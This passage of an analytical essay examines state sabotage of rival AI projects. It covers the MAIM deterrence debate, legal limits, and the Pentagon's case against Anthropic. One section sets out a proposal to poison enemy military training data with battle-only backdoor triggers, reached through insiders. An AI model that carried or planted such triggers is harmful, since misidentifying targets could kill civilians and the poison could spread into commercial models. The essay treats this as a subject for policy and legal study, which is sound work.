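Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project but not prevent it. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier checkpoint, and an attack designed to destroy chips would have to reach many kinds of hardware run by different organisations. In war games Abecassis has observed, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both teams but never completely stopped either. War games are better evidence of what their players believe than of what would happen.

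Destroying the buildings would not be much easier. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading developers' security is lax, their data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take money and time away from research, so even a threat that nobody carried out would slow a rival.

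Model sabotage is the least convincing part of this case, because a developer can restore the weights from a clean copy, and hidden interference with one training run does little harm. A shortage of chips or electricity would last longer. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) list chips, electricity, water, datasets and skilled workers as points where one country could hold back another's AI. They postpone covering poisoned training data until later versions of their model. They also mention that Iran has targeted data centres with drones, though nobody has used such attacks to stop a superintelligence project.

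MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security policy. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival would see the protection as a drastic escalation. But a developer needs strong protection to keep criminals and other states from stealing or corrupting its models, and the same protection would make those models harder to sabotage.

### Deterring the attempt

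*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical study of AI races, gives a formula for nuclear deterrence. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. If π is 0.1 and I is small, the prize must be worth more than nine times the damage of a nuclear war.

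Applied to MAIM, π is the chance that an AI project survives sabotage and D is the loss if it does not. If π is 0.1, the gamble is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than nine times the lost project. World dominance, the prize in the first premise, would be worth far more than that to a government that wanted it. The first and last premises are therefore in tension, because the prize that rivals fear also gives a government reason to take the gamble.

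In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also argued that a state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. If the state loses D by backing down as well, the required prize falls to I/π − D, and the threat has almost no force. Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal partly avoids this problem because it ties the threat to especially risky methods, such as a recursion. A state could give those up and keep the rest of its AI, so it would lose less by backing down. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM would be worth having even if it only slowed a determined rival and revealed its intentions.

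Abecassis concludes that a threat strong enough to deter would have to include punishment beyond the AI project. But punishment invites retaliation, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, so American leaders might not believe a Chinese threat of such punishment.

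Hendrycks and Khoja say this criticism judges MAIM by the wrong standard, because MAIM relies on disabling a project in advance, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and not on the ability to strike back. That answers the worry that a saboteur might lose its means of retaliation, but not the worry that the victim would retaliate. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

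Secrecy also makes sabotage less useful as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues say that states' readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it and knows that the other knows. If an attack looks like a hardware fault, the victim cannot learn from it what it must stop doing. Fast16 may have wasted Iranian engineers' time, but it could not deter anyone while it was secret. Announcing the method would make the threat believable but would also help the victim block the attack.

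Hendrycks and Khoja say the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur. This is true when the victim knows that sabotage occurred, as Iran did after 2010. So the techniques that are best at escaping notice can delay a rival but do little to deter one. They could even make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win.

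### Alternatives from 2026

Two RAND proposals from 2026 drop the threat of sabotage. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States gather better intelligence, keep up in AI and make its own systems hard to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it, likewise recommends an AI industry that can withstand attack, along with ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces.

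These proposals avoid a standing threat of sabotage but leave open what a state should do if a rival appears close to superintelligence. Mazarr admits that a single clear threshold could change the situation. Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could monitor chips and data centres more easily than research, but states would have to give up some of AI's benefits before anyone had proved the danger. Mutual promises would need China's agreement, but the United States could make its AI industry more resilient without China's cooperation.

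### The military case for poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, makes a more limited argument in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. He wants US agencies to poison the training data of enemy military systems in peacetime, so that enemy drones might misidentify American vehicles in a war. He argues that poisoning data takes few resources compared with finding and removing the poison, and that an enemy that only suspected poisoning might stop trusting its software and return to slower human analysis.

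Armies keep much of their training data private, so Conti considers an insider the most reliable way to reach it, though also the riskiest. Conti calls this route "not hypothetical" and cites the many Chinese students who take AI doctorates in the United States. This is weak evidence, because over 90 per cent of them stay there afterwards and so would not be working in the Chinese laboratories that the operation needed to reach.

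Poisoning could also spread beyond its intended targets. Conti would aim only at military systems and use triggers that occur only in battle. But armies often adapt civilian technology, and Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. If American agents poisoned data that such a company used, the backdoor could end up in products sold in the United States.

Conti acknowledges that retaliation in kind would hurt the United States badly, because its military relies on public, commercial and foreign datasets. Conti also warns that an enemy whose corrupted weapon killed civilians could blame Washington, especially if it found traces of the poison. The accusation might be fair, since a system that has become worse at recognising American tanks could mistake something else for one, and the enemy may keep using it. Conti proposes careful targeting and oversight, but no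 one can fully test a trigger on a private system before a war.

### When sabotage would break international law

No treaty specifically covers corrupting an AI model, so lawyers apply general rules. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen's *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute summary of their chapter in a 2024 book, examines possible US operations against China's training data. Corn and Jensen stress that they are not recommending such operations.

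**Use of force.** The UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other, except with the affected state's consent, with Security Council approval or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. Many lawyers compare a cyber operation's effects with those of a conventional weapon. Under that test, lowering a model's test scores would not be a use of force, though making a power plant explode would be. Many argue that Stuxnet was a use of force, but according to Corn and Jensen no state has said so.

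The use-of-force threshold is contested for military targets. France said in 2019 that breaking into military systems to weaken French defences could be a use of force even without physical damage. On that view, Conti's plan might be a use of force if the target were French.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "could be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage self-defence. Corn and Jensen, by contrast, consider China's AI development extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not lawfully bomb a Chinese data centre to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to change as governments recognise the danger. Unless they do, the upper steps of the MAIM ladder are illegal in most circumstances, and threatening to take them may be too.

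The rule against unlawful intervention bars a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic or defence policy. Corn and Jensen consider the intended result more important than the act of corrupting data or who owns the data. If the United States meant to dictate China's choices or take away a protected power, the operation might be coercive. They believe a carefully designed operation could avoid this, but note that there is little state practice to judge by.

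Lawyers disagree about whether secret sabotage can be coercive, since the victim receives no demand. An open threat to ruin a rival's project unless it stops comes much closer to coercion. Announcing MAIM's threat therefore makes it a better deterrent but also harder to defend legally.

States disagree about whether hacking into computers in another country is unlawful in itself. France treats unauthorised intrusion into its systems as a possible breach of its sovereignty. The British government has said since 2018 that it knows of no separate rule against such intrusions. Replacing the weights on a foreign company's server would normally be illegal under the French view, even if the harm were slight, but lawful under the British view unless it amounted to intervention or force.

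Poisoned web pages fit these rules poorly. The poisoner can publish them in its own country and wait for a foreign developer's software to collect them, without entering a foreign computer. A victim state could argue that the harmful effect occurred on its territory, but it would first have to prove who published the text and why.

### During an armed conflict

Once an armed conflict begins, the law of armed conflict also applies. Forces may attack only military objectives. They must take precautions to reduce civilian harm, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. They may deceive the enemy with ruses such as decoys and misinformation, and poisoning a model so that it fails to detect a tank resembles such a ruse. Conti would apply the same principles in peacetime as a matter of policy.

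Lawyers disagree about whether these rules protect civilian data. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of law and cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data was not an "object" because nobody can see or touch it. Israel has taken a similar position, while France says that the rules protect civilian data. A model's weights are data, so the answer determines whether an army could lawfully delete a civilian company's model without damaging equipment. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts disabling a computer system as an attack even without physical damage. Deleting a model's weights would probably meet that test if it stopped a service from working.

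If a company supplies the same model to soldiers and hospitals, the military use might make the model a lawful target, but an attacker would still have to take the expected harm to patients into account. An attacker who poisons the model without being able to predict who will use it cannot properly estimate that harm.

### US covert-action rules

Under US law, a covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while concealing the government's role. The president must approve it in a written finding, and the government must inform the intelligence committees of Congress. In exceptional cases, the president may limit this notice to eight congressional leaders.

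The law also forbids covert actions intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. This restriction matters for poisoned public text because American and foreign developers collect the same web pages. An agency that planted political claims to mislead a Chinese model could also change the answers that Americans receive. Because the law covers only intended influence, an agency that did not want this result may be protected, but it would have trouble explaining how it had planned to avoid affecting Americans.

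Conti would have an intelligence agency lead the poisoning, with technical help from the military, as in the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Conti also relies on a Defense Department manual on intelligence activities, but the manual mainly regulates the collection of information about Americans, so it is weak authority for sabotaging foreign weapons.

The military may not need a presidential finding to sabotage an AI model. The covert-action law exempts traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress included secret military cyber operations in that category. The Defense Department must notify the armed services committees of sensitive operations within 48 hours. Without a finding, fewer people outside the Pentagon would review an operation beforehand, even though it might affect civilian models.

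### What governments have done about model integrity

Most public government action has been defensive. In May 2025, US agencies and their partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations to track where training data comes from and to use digital signatures to detect changes to it. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to guard, where appropriate, against attacks including data poisoning and the corruption of pretrained components.

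Governments also worry about models from rival countries. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for checking such models for backdoors. That September, a US government evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The evaluation did not establish who had caused this bias or whether it was deliberate.

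The US government's strongest legal action on model integrity has been against an American company, Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk under two laws. Lawfare explains that one law covers Defense Department contracts and the other could exclude a company from all federal contracts. Only one earlier use of these powers, in September 2025, had been publicly reported.

Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington that a federal court in California had blocked the designation under the Defense Department law in March, while the case continued. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government would probably appeal the California court's later ruling. The Washington court was considering the broader law. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Washington judges asked at the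 hearing whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's models justified the designation and whether the government could have ended the relationship less drastically.

In September 2026 the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The reasoning has some technical basis, because a customer cannot reliably find a hidden change in a model and must trust the vendor. But every vendor that trains and updates a model has the same ability, including those that accept all of the Pentagon's terms. If this ability is enough to justify exclusion, the government could exclude any of them without evidence of tampering.

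In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA criticised the ruling for widening the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says the secretary did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

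The ruling still stood in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.
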